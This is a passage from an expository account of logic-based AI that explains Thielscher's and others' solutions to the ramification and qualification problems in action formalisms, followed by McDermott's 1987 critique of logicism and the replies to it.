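After somebody raises latch 2, the state is {Up1, Up2, ¬Open}, which violates the constraint. The only effect so far is Up2. The relationship triggered by Up2 applies because latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed. The other does not apply because Up1 was already true and is not an effect of the action. Applying the relationship triggered by Up2 gives {Up1, Up2, Open}, which satisfies the constraint. Neither relationship could make latch 1 drop.

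The record of effects is necessary because the state alone may not determine which repair is right. For example, two switches may be joined by a spring so that they cannot both be closed. If one is already closed and somebody closes the other, the first should open. The intermediate state has both switches closed whichever was closed first, so the right repair depends on which switch was just closed.

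A program can generate the causal relationships from the constraints and a list of which fluents may directly influence which others, so nobody has to write them all by hand. It rewrites each constraint as a series of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The suitcase constraint becomes ¬Up1 ∨ ¬Up2 ∨ Open. If an effect makes one alternative false while the other two are false, making either of those two true restores the constraint. This gives six combinations of an effect and a repair, including "Up2 causes ¬Up1 if ¬Open". If we list only that each latch may influence Open, the program keeps the two relationships above and discards the other four.

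For the circuit with the relay, we list that switches 1 and 2 may influence the bulb, that switches 1 and 3 may influence the relay, and that the relay may influence switch 2. These five influences give nine causal relationships. When somebody closes switch 3, only two apply in turn:

1. Sw3 causes Relay if ¬Sw1
2. Relay causes ¬Sw2

No relationship moves switch 1, so the program finds only the expected result. We did not need to rank the fluents or trace the indirect influence of switch 3 on switch 2. McCain and Turner's test also gives the right answer here, because it cannot derive that switch 1 has moved.

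The approach also avoids the growth in the number of descriptions. For the main switch with ten circuits, it requires 40 causal relationships instead of the 2,048 descriptions, and at most ten apply when someone operates the main switch. In the worst case, the number of relationships grows exponentially with the size of the constraints. But if each constraint involves few fluents, Thielscher expected the total to grow only in proportion to the number of fluents.

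### Causes that last only an instant

Thielscher then changed the circuit so that closing switch 1 supplies current to both the bulb and the relay, and added a light detector that stays on once it has registered any light. The constraints are now:

- Sw1 ∧ Sw2 ↔ Light
- Sw1 ∧ Sw3 ↔ Relay
- Relay → ¬Sw2
- Light → Detect

Switches 2 and 3 are closed, and everything else is off. Closing switch 1 turns on the relay, which opens switch 2, so the bulb must be off in the end. But the bulb may flash before switch 2 opens, and the detector may register the flash, so we cannot conclude whether the detector will be on.

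Applying causal relationships in different orders gives both results. If the relay opens switch 2 before the bulb lights up, the detector stays off. The other order is:

1. Sw1 causes Light if Sw2
2. Light causes Detect
3. Sw1 causes Relay if Sw3
4. Relay causes ¬Sw2
5. ¬Sw2 causes ¬Light

McCain and Turner's test finds only the result in which the detector stays off. The bulb is off both before and after the action, so we cannot derive from either state that the detector has come on. According to Thielscher, Lin's method has the same limitation. The result with the detector on contains every change in the other result plus one more, so any method that minimises change excludes it. Thielscher concluded that the aim should be to avoid uncaused changes, which need not mean minimising change. He proved that when each causal law has a single fact as its consequence, his method finds every result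 that McCain and Turner's test finds. In the detector example, it also finds the result with the detector on.

But intermediate states can also produce effects that would never happen. Thielscher's *Reasoning About Actions*, published the following year, gives the example of a full bowl of soup on a table. The soup spills and leaves a stain if somebody lifts only one side of the table, but not if somebody lifts both sides at once. Each side of the table is either on the ground or in the air, and the direct effect of lifting both is that neither side is on the ground.

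The program now has to derive that both sides are in the air, but it applies one relationship at a time. If it updates the left side first, there is an intermediate state in which only the left side appears to be in the air, so the relationship for spilling applies and produces a stain. The program then corrects the position of the right side, but the stain remains.

Thielscher's remedy was to distinguish two kinds of constraint. A steady constraint is never false, even for an instant. For example, a side of the table cannot be both on the ground and in the air. A stabilising constraint may be false for a moment after an action. For example, a room takes a little while to become stuffy after somebody blocks the last duct, and soup takes a moment to spill. The program must apply the relationships from steady constraints until all those constraints are true before it may apply one relationship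 from a stabilising constraint. It then returns to the steady ones.

When somebody lifts the table, the program now raises both sides before computing any effect on the soup, so there is no stain. All the constraints in the detector circuit are stabilising, so both of its results remain possible. Whoever writes the constraints has to decide which are steady, because their form does not determine this. They could specify exact delays instead, but Thielscher thought that people often reason about such effects without knowing the delays.

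### Effects that cause each other

Some causal dependencies are circular. In an example by Marc Denecker and colleagues, two gear wheels interlock, so that turning either one turns the other. If W1 and W2 mean that the wheels are turning, the causal laws W1 ⇒ W2 and W2 ⇒ W1 are both correct. But a theory containing these laws could wrongly allow both wheels to start turning when somebody opens a window, with each wheel's turning as the only cause of the other's.

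Lin's rules, in the form we used for the suitcase, allow both wheels to start turning when the window opens. If W1 and W2 are both true after the window opens, each causes the other to be true. Both fluents then have a cause, so inertia doesn't apply to either. There is also a model in which both wheels stay still, but since the rules allow both models, we cannot conclude that the wheels stay still. Charles Elkan's earlier method, which gave necessary and sufficient conditions for causing each fluent, had the same weakness.

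McCain and Turner's test rules out the phantom movement. If we guess that both wheels have started turning, neither keeps its old value, and opening the window does not give us W1 or W2 to start from, so we cannot derive either. Thielscher's relationships also need an effect to trigger them, and opening a window provides no such effect. If somebody turns wheel 1, both methods give the correct result that wheel 2 turns too.

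Expressing this in first-order logic took longer. In *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles*, Strass and Thielscher (2013) used a result from logic programming to translate such laws into ordinary effect axioms. For each loop of effects that could support one another, they add a formula that prevents the effects from occurring without a cause outside the loop. They proved that the resulting axioms give exactly the conclusions of a separately defined transition system. The method works with both the situation calculus and the event calculus. However, the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of fluents, so the translation may be very long.

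### Compiling constraints into successor state axioms

If there are no cycles, we can put the indirect effects into successor state axioms and use regression as before. McIlraith developed a procedure for this. In her power plant example, under one constraint, water enters a tank called the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally. When somebody turns on the pump, minimal change allows three results: water enters the header, the power supply breaks down, or the pump breaks down.

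McIlraith took the causal direction from the way engineers write the constraints. The flow of water appears to the right of the arrow, so she treated the constraint as giving a cause of the flow, not of breakdowns. Two logically equivalent constraints can therefore produce different successor state axioms. If we wrote the suitcase constraint as Up2 ∧ ¬Open → ¬Up1, her procedure would treat it as giving a cause for latch 1 to drop.

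We can see how the compilation works with the suitcase. Assume that there are actions to raise and lower each latch and none that closes the suitcase. The axiom for latch 1 is

Up1(do(a,s)) ↔ a = Raise1 ∨ (Up1(s) ∧ a ≠ Lower1)

and latch 2 has a similar axiom. The suitcase is open after an action if both latches are then up, or if it was open already:

Open(do(a,s)) ↔ (Up1(do(a,s)) ∧ Up2(do(a,s))) ∨ Open(s)

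This axiom still refers to the latches after the action, so we replace those two formulas using the latches' own axioms. For the action Raise2, latch 2 is certainly up afterwards and latch 1 is as it was before, which leaves

Open(do(Raise2,s)) ↔ Up1(s) ∨ Open(s)

Since latch 1 was up, the suitcase opens. A program can make all these replacements in advance, so it no longer needs to search for a minimal state or apply causal relationships after each action.

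The replacement works only if it eventually reaches fluents that do not depend on others. McIlraith therefore required the fluents to form layers, with each constraint deriving a fluent from those in lower layers. In the power plant, the bottom layer includes the pump and power supply, the next includes the flow of water and steam, and the top contains an alarm. She proved that if the theory is consistent, the compiled axioms agree with a form of prioritized circumscription.

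The layers resemble the ranking of fluents that failed for Thielscher's relay circuit, but a program can compute them from the direction of the constraints, so the author does not have to work them out by considering the circuit as a whole. For that circuit, the order would be switches 1 and 3, then the relay, then switch 2, then the bulb. The interlocking gears cannot be layered, because each wheel would have to be below the other.

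### What the author must supply

All these methods require someone to supply the causal dependencies. The methods of Lin and of McCain and Turner take them as axioms or laws, McIlraith's takes them from the direction of the arrows, and Thielscher's takes a list of direct influences. With 200 fluents, there are 39,800 possible influences of one fluent on another, and whoever describes the domain must include all the ones that exist but can omit the rest.

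The right list depends partly on how we describe the actions. Suppose either of two parallel switches can turn on a light, and both are off. If our only actions are operating the switches, the switches influence the light and not the reverse. But we may also want an action called "turn on the light" that doesn't specify which switch is used. Sandewall argued that after this action we should be able to conclude that one switch or the other is on. Thielscher's method gives this conclusion only if we add that the light may influence the switches, although it does not in the physical circuit.

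Some dependencies do not correspond to any state constraint. For example, a counter may go up by one each time a door opens. The door can be open while the counter shows any number, so no constraint connects them. *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem* (Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré, 2002) argued that existing causal laws were too closely tied to constraints, because researchers derived the laws from constraints or used them only to make violated constraints true again.

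An error in the list can also have different consequences in different methods. If we leave out the law for the suitcase, McCain and Turner's test implies that the suitcase stays closed with both latches up. If we keep the constraint in Thielscher's method but omit the influence of latch 2 on Open, the program cannot repair the state after somebody raises latch 2, so it finds no next state and treats the action as impossible. If we wrongly add that latch 2 may influence latch 1, the result in which latch 1 drops becomes possible again.

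## Preconditions that cannot all be listed

Reiter's theories need only one precondition axiom for each action, but for most everyday actions nobody could finish writing it. McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. We could keep adding conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of more.

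McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. Someone who doesn't accept the spirit of the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. If we exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When we give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. We could add that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considered this cheating, because people solve the puzzle without being told this.

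The other standard example is a potato in a car's tail pipe, which prevents the engine from starting. Drivers don't look for one before they turn the key.

The list of preconditions has no end, and even a complete list would be useless as a checklist. If a driver had 1,000 conditions to check and each took ten seconds, checking them all would take nearly three hours, and some of the results would be out of date by the end. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, points out that a potato could get into the tail pipe while the driver is walking from there to the front door.

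Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, add two practical requirements. The person writing the conditions should be able to add or remove one without rewriting the others, and a program should not have to prove separately that each known obstacle is absent.

### Preconditions hidden in state constraints

Some authors use "qualification problem" for the narrower task of finding preconditions that follow from state constraints. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith treated it this way in 1988, as did Fangzhen Lin and Reiter in 1994. This is difficult because a state constraint may either forbid an action or give it an indirect effect.

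Consider two constraints on the positions of blocks:

- At(x,p,s) ∧ At(x,q,s) → p = q
- At(x,p,s) ∧ At(y,p,s) → x = y

The top constraint means that no block is in two places at once, and the bottom one means that no place holds two blocks. Suppose block A is at place 1, block B is at place 2, and the robot moves A to place 2. If nothing else changed, A would be in both places, violating the top constraint, and place 2 would hold both blocks, violating the bottom one.

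We want to treat these violations differently. A leaves place 1 as an indirect effect of the move, but B's presence in place 2 should instead prevent the move. The constraints have the same logical form, so we cannot tell from the form which of them forbids the move. The bottom constraint does not always forbid it, either. If the blocks slide along a track, A may push B out of the way, and the same formula then gives the move an indirect effect.

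The methods for indirect effects can make this distinction, because they require information about what causes what. Suppose we write that a block's arrival at one place causes it to leave any other, but we write no causal law by which one block displaces another. Thielscher's method then removes A from place 1 but has no way to move B. It finds no next state that satisfies both constraints, so it treats the move as impossible. We can also write the hidden precondition as an axiom:

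Poss(Move(x,p),s) → ¬∃y (y ≠ x ∧ At(y,p,s))

This narrow problem is finite, since somebody has already written the constraints and a program can work out what they imply. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* argued that this was not the problem McCarthy had meant. A robot has to establish that place 2 is free before it can rely on a plan to put a block there. McCarthy was concerned with conditions that a robot should assume without establishing them, including ones nobody has written down.

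### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy proposed writing that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. He admitted that this seems to mean only that a boat can be used unless it can't. But he thought the rule was still useful to a program because it suggests a plan that uses the boat. The rule also becomes informative once we assume that nothing prevents an action except what the known facts imply.

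For moving blocks, the rule in our notation is

∀z ¬Prevents(z,Move(x,y),s) → Holds(On(x,y),do(Move(x,y),s))

McCarthy listed three obstacles to the move: x or y is not a block, either has another block on top of it, or x is too heavy. Circumscribing Prevents, which means making it true of as few things as possible, lets the program conclude that there are no others. If A and C are blocks with nothing on them and A is not too heavy, the move succeeds. The program may have to assume some of these facts too, such as that C is clear. McCarthy noted that the quality of the result depends on how well the program searches for relevant facts.

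A simpler version uses an abnormality predicate. Let Ab(a,s) mean that something unusual makes action a impossible in situation s. (In the law of inertia, Ab marked fluents that changed.) For the car, we write:

- Poss(Start,s) ↔ ¬Running(s) ∧ ¬Ab(Start,s)
- Potato(s) → Clogged(s)
- Clogged(s) → Ab(Start,s)

The driver must establish that the engine is not already running, but can assume that starting it is not abnormal. If all we know about S0 is that the engine is off, minimising Ab gives Poss(Start,S0). If we add Potato(S0), the axioms imply Ab(Start,S0), and we withdraw the conclusion. We can account for an empty fuel tank by adding one axiom, that an empty tank makes starting abnormal, without changing the others.

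This version also stays consistent when an action fails unexpectedly. Suppose the engine is off but fails to start, and we don't know why. From this we can conclude only that something is abnormal, whereas an axiom stating that starting is possible whenever the engine is off would contradict the observation.

### Thielscher's counterexample

Suppose somebody puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. We add these axioms about the potato:

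- Poss(PutPotato,s) ↔ ¬Potato(s) ∧ ¬Ab(PutPotato,s)
- Poss(PutPotato,s) → Potato(do(PutPotato,s))
- Heavy(s) → Ab(PutPotato,s)

Heavy means that the potato is too heavy to lift. A failed attempt changes nothing. At first, the engine is off, there is no potato in the pipe, and we have no reason to think that anything is wrong. S1 is the situation after the first action.

We expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. But Thielscher showed that minimising Ab over all situations also allows a model in which the potato does not go in and the engine starts.

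| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the potato in | Succeeds | Fails |
| Tail pipe in S1 | Clogged | Clear |
| Starting the engine in S1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Abnormality in the sequence | Ab(Start,S1) | Ab(PutPotato,S0) |

If the potato goes in, starting the engine must be abnormal. In the unwanted model, putting the potato in fails for no reason, so starting the engine need not be abnormal. Each model has one abnormality that the other lacks, so neither is smaller, as in the Yale shooting problem. We therefore cannot conclude that the potato goes in, or that the engine fails to start.

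The problem can arise even if nobody performs the action that causes the trouble. Thielscher gave an example, and credited Lifschitz with discovering the general difficulty in 1987. A robot has some glue and could use it to fix block A to the table, which would make A immovable. It hasn't done so, and the question is whether it can put A on block B. The situation calculus also describes what *would* happen if the robot glued A down, and it counts as an abnormality that A would then be immovable. This abnormality is absent from some minimal models because A is immovable from the start, so the robot can neither glue it nor move it. In other minimal models, the gripper doesn't work or the glue is unusable. Thielscher found that no single action was possible in every minimal model, which left the robot "paralyzed".

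Chronological minimisation, which prefers abnormalities to come as late as possible, gives the right answer about the potato. Putting it in the tail pipe comes first, so this action succeeds. But the method fails in an example that Sandewall suggested to Thielscher, where a prankster goes round the neighbourhood putting potatoes in tail pipes. After we wait a while, there may or may not be a potato in ours. Since we cannot prove that there is one, chronological minimisation implies that the engine will start, when we should conclude only that it might.

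### Obstacles that need a cause

Thielscher's remedy was to treat Ab(Start) and Ab(PutPotato) as fluents that are false by default in the initial situation. After that, inertia applies to them as to other fluents, so they become true only if something causes them to. The same default applies to unusual circumstances such as Potato, Clogged and Heavy.

We also need causal relationships, the one-way rules that Thielscher used for indirect effects:

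- Potato causes Clogged
- Clogged causes Ab(Start)
- Heavy causes Ab(PutPotato)

Similar rules remove an abnormality when its cause disappears, so the engine can start again after somebody clears the pipe.

To compare two models, we look only at which of the unusual fluents are true in S0. One model is less abnormal than another if its set of them is a proper subset of the other's. We can now work through the example:

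1. In S0, it is consistent to assume that none of the unusual fluents is true. Every preferred model therefore starts this way.
2. Putting the potato in is not abnormal, so it succeeds.
3. The potato causes the pipe to be clogged, which causes starting to be abnormal.
4. The engine does not start.

In the unwanted model, Ab(PutPotato) has to be true in S0, so this model is more abnormal than the expected one. The expected model still contains an abnormality in S1, but that abnormality doesn't count against the model because an action caused it. Thielscher remarked that an engine that fails to start after somebody has clogged the tail pipe is hardly abnormal.

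The method also gives the right answer about the prankster. We describe waiting as an action that may or may not put a potato in the pipe. Both results begin with the same normal initial situation, so neither is preferred, and we cannot conclude that the engine will start.

In this 1996 version, an obstacle can appear later only as an effect of an action in the description. Thielscher's longer paper also allows outside causes to create or remove obstacles between one situation and the next. At each step, a default rule lets the reasoner assume that this has not happened. If a robot moves several blocks without trouble and then fails to move the next one, it can conclude that something went wrong along the way. The drawback is that the minimisation covers every step again, but it applies to outside causes rather than abnormalities, so an obstacle that an action causes is still exempt.

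### Explaining a failure

When an action fails, an agent needs to work out why. Suppose we have listed all the faults we can think of:

Ab(Start,s) ↔ Clogged(s) ∨ NoFuel(s) ∨ LowBattery(s) ∨ EngineFault(s)

The engine is off and will not start, but the tail pipe is clear and there is fuel in the tank. Starting must be abnormal, so at least one of the four faults is present, and we have ruled out two of them. Minimising the faults leaves two preferred models, one with a low battery and one with an engine fault, so we can conclude that one or the other is the cause.

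This reasoning uses the axiom from left to right, which is correct only if the list of faults is complete. Suppose the engine fails to start, we wait for a minute, and then it starts. If waiting has no effect on any of the four faults, whichever one prevented the first attempt should have prevented the second too, so the observations contradict the axioms. Thielscher called such a failure miraculous, meaning that the description does not explain it. He let a model contain miracles, each attached to a particular sequence of actions, and minimised them before anything else. In this example, the preferred model has one miracle, at the first attempt, and no other faults. The theory stays consistent but does not identify what was wrong.

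Some explanations are often more likely than others. Suppose a robot fails to lift a toy block, and either the block is stuck or the gripper is broken. Toy blocks are made to be moved, so a broken gripper is the better guess. In his longer paper, Thielscher expressed this by ranking the default rules, so that the reasoner gives up the assumption that the gripper works before the assumption that the block can be moved.

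Some actions are possible but do not have their usual effects. For example, a robot may pick up a block and drop it on the way. This may be an accident, which will probably not happen again, or the block may be slippery, in which case it will. The robot should first assume an accident and try again, but conclude that the block is slippery if it drops it a second time. A ranking of individual rules cannot express this, because one accident is a better explanation than a slippery block but two accidents are a worse one. Thielscher therefore ranked sets of rules. With this ranking, the axioms imply after one failure that another attempt will succeed, and after two that the block is slippery.

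### Recovering from failure

A robot that has found an explanation can use it to make a new plan. Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, built this into FLUX, a programming language based on the fluent calculus. The program works in a cycle:

1. It makes a plan, assuming that no outside cause will interfere.
2. It carries out the plan one action at a time and monitors the results.
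3. If an action fails or has the wrong effect, it searches for an assumption whose failure would account for what it has observed so far, trying the likeliest explanations first.
4. It adds the explanation to its description of the current state and makes a new plan.

If every action succeeds, the program does no more work than an ordinary planner. To keep the search short, it considers only explanations with a single fault, which Martin and Thielscher thought was enough for most of the intended applications.

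They tested the program with a small LEGO robot that delivered objects between offices on a cardboard floor plan, where black lines served as tracks and bright markers as offices. When something unexpected happened, the program concluded that the robot had missed a marker much earlier, worked out where the robot really was and planned a new route. An error like this is hard to find by looking only at the last action, because it may not cause a failure until several steps later. But the program had to consider only two kinds of abnormality, both defined by its designers, which made the test easier.

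The separate program that monitored Shakey's plans could detect that a plan had failed without identifying a cause. FLUX uses the same descriptions of actions for planning and for explaining failures, so diagnosis doesn't require a separate set of rules.

### Two other formalisms

Another way to avoid unwanted models is to carry out the minimisations separately. Lifschitz developed a notation for this in *Nested Abnormality Theories*, which groups axioms into nested blocks. Each block has its own circumscription, and the result of an inner block becomes an axiom of the outer one. The outer minimisation therefore cannot exchange an exception in the inner block for one of its own. Kartha's *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (2001) used such theories to combine solutions to the frame and qualification problems in the situation calculus.

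The nesting makes reasoning computationally harder. Cadoli et al. (2001), in *Complexity of Nested Circumscription and Abnormality Theories*, proved that reasoning with these theories is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains harder problems than Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, the class for ordinary propositional circumscription. Cadoli et al. also found easier restricted cases, including one that a program can solve efficiently.

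Kvarnström and Doherty used TAL-Q, a logic with explicit times. Actions in TAL-Q can take time, whereas in the methods described so far an action is a single step from one situation to the next. Somebody could therefore put the potato in the tail pipe while the driver is already turning the key. TAL-Q also has fluents that take a default value whenever nothing gives them another one. Such a fluent can represent whether an action is possible. It is true by default, and a rule can make it false while an obstacle is present. Thielscher's abnormalities, by contrast, persist until something removes them. The circumscription used in TAL-Q reduces to first-order logic, so an ordinary theorem prover can handle it.

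Kvarnström and Doherty also pointed out that researchers have to decide what a failed action does. The potato example assumes that it does nothing. In other cases it may have a known effect, as when a robot drops a block on the table. It may also have unknown effects, which either last only as long as the action or set off further events afterwards, as may happen when a robot fails to pick up a full glass. Kvarnström and Doherty thought that there was no single qualification problem to solve, and that different assumptions of this kind called for different solutions. They did not prove which class of examples their method handles correctly, although Sandewall had done this for methods of inertia.

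### Using probabilities

A program could instead assign a probability to each obstacle. Suppose an engine fails to start on 2% of attempts: 1% of attempts fail because of a low battery, 0.6% because of an empty tank, and 0.4% because of something else. We ignore the chance of two faults at once. Without checking anything, the driver can expect a 98% chance that the engine will start. If it fails, there is a 50% chance that the battery is low, a 30% chance that the tank is empty, and a 20% chance of some other fault. If the driver finds fuel in the tank, the probability of a low battery rises to 1/1.4, or about 71%. Thielscher's rankings put explanations in a similar order, but without numbers.

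Probabilities also account for small risks that add up over a long plan, which are lost in default reasoning. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success. A default reasoner assumes at each step that nothing is abnormal, so it concludes that the whole plan will succeed. But the plan's chance of success is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. A robot that can compute this can compare the plan with a shorter one, or with checking something first, which default logic gives it no way to do.

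McCarthy had already considered and rejected using probabilities to rule out the bridge in the missionaries puzzle. He doubted that the situation in the puzzle had a probability at all, which makes it hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. His stronger argument was that people think of the normal interpretation before bridges and sea monsters occur to them. Assigning probabilities requires a set of possibilities, and people usually don't construct one that includes sea monsters. So he thought a program needed a way to arrive at the normal interpretation, with or without probabilities.

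This argument is weaker for the car, because we can observe how often engines fail to start. We also don't have to name every fault, since we can assign a single probability to all the unnamed ones. But the driver can't use this figure to decide what to repair, and it doesn't change in the right way when new evidence arrives. If the driver sees a child running away from the car with a bag of potatoes, the probability of a failure should go up, but the program can infer this only if somebody has described how potatoes affect engines.

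Probabilities also don't specify whether an obstacle persists. Suppose an engine starts on 98% of mornings but has just failed to start. If the battery is flat, a second attempt a moment later has a much lower chance of success than 98%. A probabilistic model has to include which faults last and which go away, just as Thielscher had to distinguish slippery blocks from accidents. It still needs a description of causes and effects in addition to the probabilities.

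### Naming the exceptions

All these methods depend on somebody having named the relevant exceptions, or having grouped them under a general heading. McCarthy recognised that his approach had this price. To state that a boat works unless something prevents it, we have to treat the "somethings" as objects that sentences can be about. He expected some philosophers to object, and challenged them to express the sentence "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such objects. With them it is easy to write:

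∃z (WrongWith(z,Boat) ∧ z ≠ Leakiness)

Thielscher likewise thought that the only way to deal with an endless list was to introduce a few general propositions, such as "the block cannot be moved" or "the gripper is not working", that each cover an unlimited number of causes. In the axiom for starting the car, we could add OtherFault as a fifth alternative. A failure from an unforeseen cause then no longer contradicts the axiom, provided the other observations are consistent with a fault that persists.

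This deals with the endless list, but only partly with the work of checking it. The driver no longer has to look in the tail pipe, but before a program can assume that starting is not abnormal, it has to make sure that this is consistent with everything in its knowledge base. An ordinary theorem prover does this by considering each listed obstacle in turn, so a list of 1,000 obstacles still requires 1,000 checks, made in the program's memory rather than on the car. Charles Elkan drew attention to this computational problem in 1995. Thielscher left it unsolved, but suggested that a solution would need a different kind of computation, probably parallel, in which each constraint stays inactive until some piece of information activates it.

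A general heading also cannot replace specific knowledge for prediction. If nobody has written that a potato in the tail pipe clogs it, a program that is told about the potato still concludes that the engine will start. When the engine doesn't start, the program can infer some other fault, but it has no reason to connect that fault with the potato.

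## What critics concluded about logic and relevance

The solutions to the frame, ramification and qualification problems all let a program draw the right conclusions from axioms that somebody has written. In the 1980s, critics raised two doubts about whether this could ever amount to common sense. Drew McDermott, until then a prominent advocate of logic in AI, argued that most everyday reasoning is not deduction, so axioms would not account for it however well people wrote them. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor asked how a mind with a huge number of beliefs finds the few that are relevant to what it is doing. An answer to one criticism may not answer the other, though people often conflate them.

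### McDermott's argument

In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), McDermott started from a proposal by Patrick Hayes to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, independently of any computer program. He called the position behind it logicist and set out the reasoning for it, which goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent program needs a lot of knowledge, and it must represent this knowledge somehow.
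2. People can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program. Otherwise they will concentrate on the program and neglect the knowledge.
3. The notation therefore needs a meaning that does not depend on any program. Logic has one, because logicians define the meaning of its sentences through models.
4. With no program to run, the way to test a set of axioms is to see what follows from it.
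5. The method can therefore succeed only if a large share of everyday inferences are deductions, or nearly so.

One of McDermott's examples, using a paper clip as a key chain, makes step 2 attractive. To work out whether this is possible, we need facts about the holes in keys, the size of paper clips and the way wire bends. Hardly anyone would write these facts down just for key chains, so they have to be in a form that a program can use for many purposes. If a fact is built into a procedure that uses it in only one way, somebody has to represent it again for the next use.

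But McDermott thought the condition in step 5 was false, because very few interesting inferences are deductions. For example, a person who sees an empty soda cup can infer what emptied it. We could write an explanation closure axiom stating that a full cup becomes empty only if somebody drinks the soda, spills it or leaves it to dry up. We could then deduce that one of these things happened, but a person also infers which one. McDermott also pointed out that people do not prove that their plans will work before they act on them.

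McDermott considered six defences that a logicist might offer. One was to describe an idealised world, in which more of the inferences are deductive. Another was to add a metatheory, a further set of axioms about how to use the original ones. He replied that there was nothing to say about metatheories in general, and too much to say about any particular case. He wrote that if a metatheory can be as powerful as we like, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

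Nonmonotonic logic offered a more promising defence. Many everyday inferences might be deductions from what we know together with the assumption that nothing unusual has happened. McDermott challenged this defence with the Yale shooting problem, his own result with Steve Hanks. The logics failed to conclude that Fred dies, and he took this as evidence that they did not explain everyday inferences even in very simple cases. He also objected that no program could compute all their conclusions. Without this defence, he saw little point in writing axioms before programs.

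### Replies from the logicists

The journal *Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with commentaries. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott's change of mind to that of a disillusioned Communist or a defrocked priest, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to fit the comparison exactly. McCarthy and his colleagues at Stanford had already drafted replies in 1986.

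*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned draft in McCarthy's computer files, rejects the way McDermott put the question. It argues that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully carry out by deduction, whether or not people reach them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry may conclude from visual intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Deductive geometry turns the same inference into a proof. A programmer could always see that a program in ALGOL, an early programming language, tested for prime numbers, but this became a deduction only when somebody invented a formal semantics for ALGOL. Each such extension of deduction took years of slow work, and the draft predicts the same for common-sense physics.

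This is a good answer to the claim that few inferences are deductions so far. It doesn't help much with the soda cup, because no semantics could make "somebody drank the soda" follow from "the cup is empty". *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), another unsigned file from McCarthy's directory, accepts that the inference about the cup takes more than deduction, although deduction is an essential part of it. The notes also separate two tasks in planning. Within a model of the situation, a planner does something very like proving that the plan will work. Deciding whether the model fits the world well enough also takes other kinds of reasoning. This is a fairly good description of the planners we have looked at. For example, Green's QA3 proved that its plans would work, but Green had already chosen the axioms.

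The notes are more confident about the Fred example. McCarthy's group had already produced two new formalisms that gave earlier events priority, so that Fred died as expected. The notes say that McDermott might find a harder problem that would take years to solve, but that the logicists would keep trying. They also predict that anyone who designs a rival formalism for expressing common sense will end up reintroducing most of logic.

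McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, a draft under his own name, was more cautious. He discussed an example by Lifschitz that resembles the shooting. Three blocks are on a table, and a robot tries to put A on B and then B on C. It cannot move a block that has something on top of it, so if the first move succeeds, the second must fail. Let M1 and M2 mean that the two moves succeed, and let Ab1 and Ab2 mean that something abnormal affects them:

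- ¬Ab1 → M1
- M1 → ¬M2
- ¬Ab2 → M2

We expect the robot to put A on B and then fail to move B. But minimising Ab1 and Ab2 together also gives a minimal model in which the robot fails to move A for no reason and then succeeds in moving B.

McCarthy explained that this happens because the middle axiom is equivalent to "M1 and M2 are not both true", so exchanging the numbers 1 and 2 leaves the meaning of the axioms unchanged. For every model in which only the move of A succeeds, there is a mirror image in which only the move of B does, so the axioms alone give us no reason to prefer the model we want. As with the canaries, McCarthy could get the right answer only by setting a priority by hand. He concluded that a better method would have to take account of which side of the arrow each formula is on, or mention causes explicitly.

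Later researchers did both, with the one-way rules of logic programs and with causal laws. The Yale shooting result therefore did not establish that nonmonotonic logic was a dead end, as McDermott's dismissal of the defence required.

### If most reasoning is not deduction

Several commentators agreed with McDermott about deduction but drew different conclusions. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that logicists had overlooked that reasoning is an activity. Countless conclusions follow from any set of beliefs, and most of them are useless. Which ones are worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on their motives.

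Doyle still wanted people to write knowledge down before programming, but he thought they should include an agent's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs. A default, for example, can express a preference for making a particular assumption. He argued that a program could compute with defaults understood this way, without the consistency tests that make nonmonotonic logic uncomputable.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They argued that logic can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but does not generate possible plans or determine which plan is better. They also rejected writing down the knowledge before building the program. In their experience with expert systems, programs that use specialists' knowledge to solve practical problems, much of this knowledge was missing from textbooks. The builders discovered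 what was missing by letting a specialist work with an unfinished program and comparing the two.

Bobrow and Stefik also doubted that anyone could add a fact and rely on the program to organise it. Someone has to decide where the program will use it, and "it takes knowledge to add knowledge". This counts against McCarthy's hope that people could add facts to the advice taker without knowing its contents.

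Carl Hewitt of MIT thought that all six defences missed a problem. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he argued that large bodies of knowledge come from many sources and inevitably contain contradictions. For example, in one small theory of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, we can prove that it is safe on 1 July 1987, and in another we can prove that it is not. If we combine the two in classical logic, we can prove any statement at all. Hewitt valued deduction within each theory, but thought that people had to use debate and negotiation to decide between theories. Default logic could put the two conclusions in separate extensions, as it does with Nixon's pacifism, but it would not determine which one to accept.

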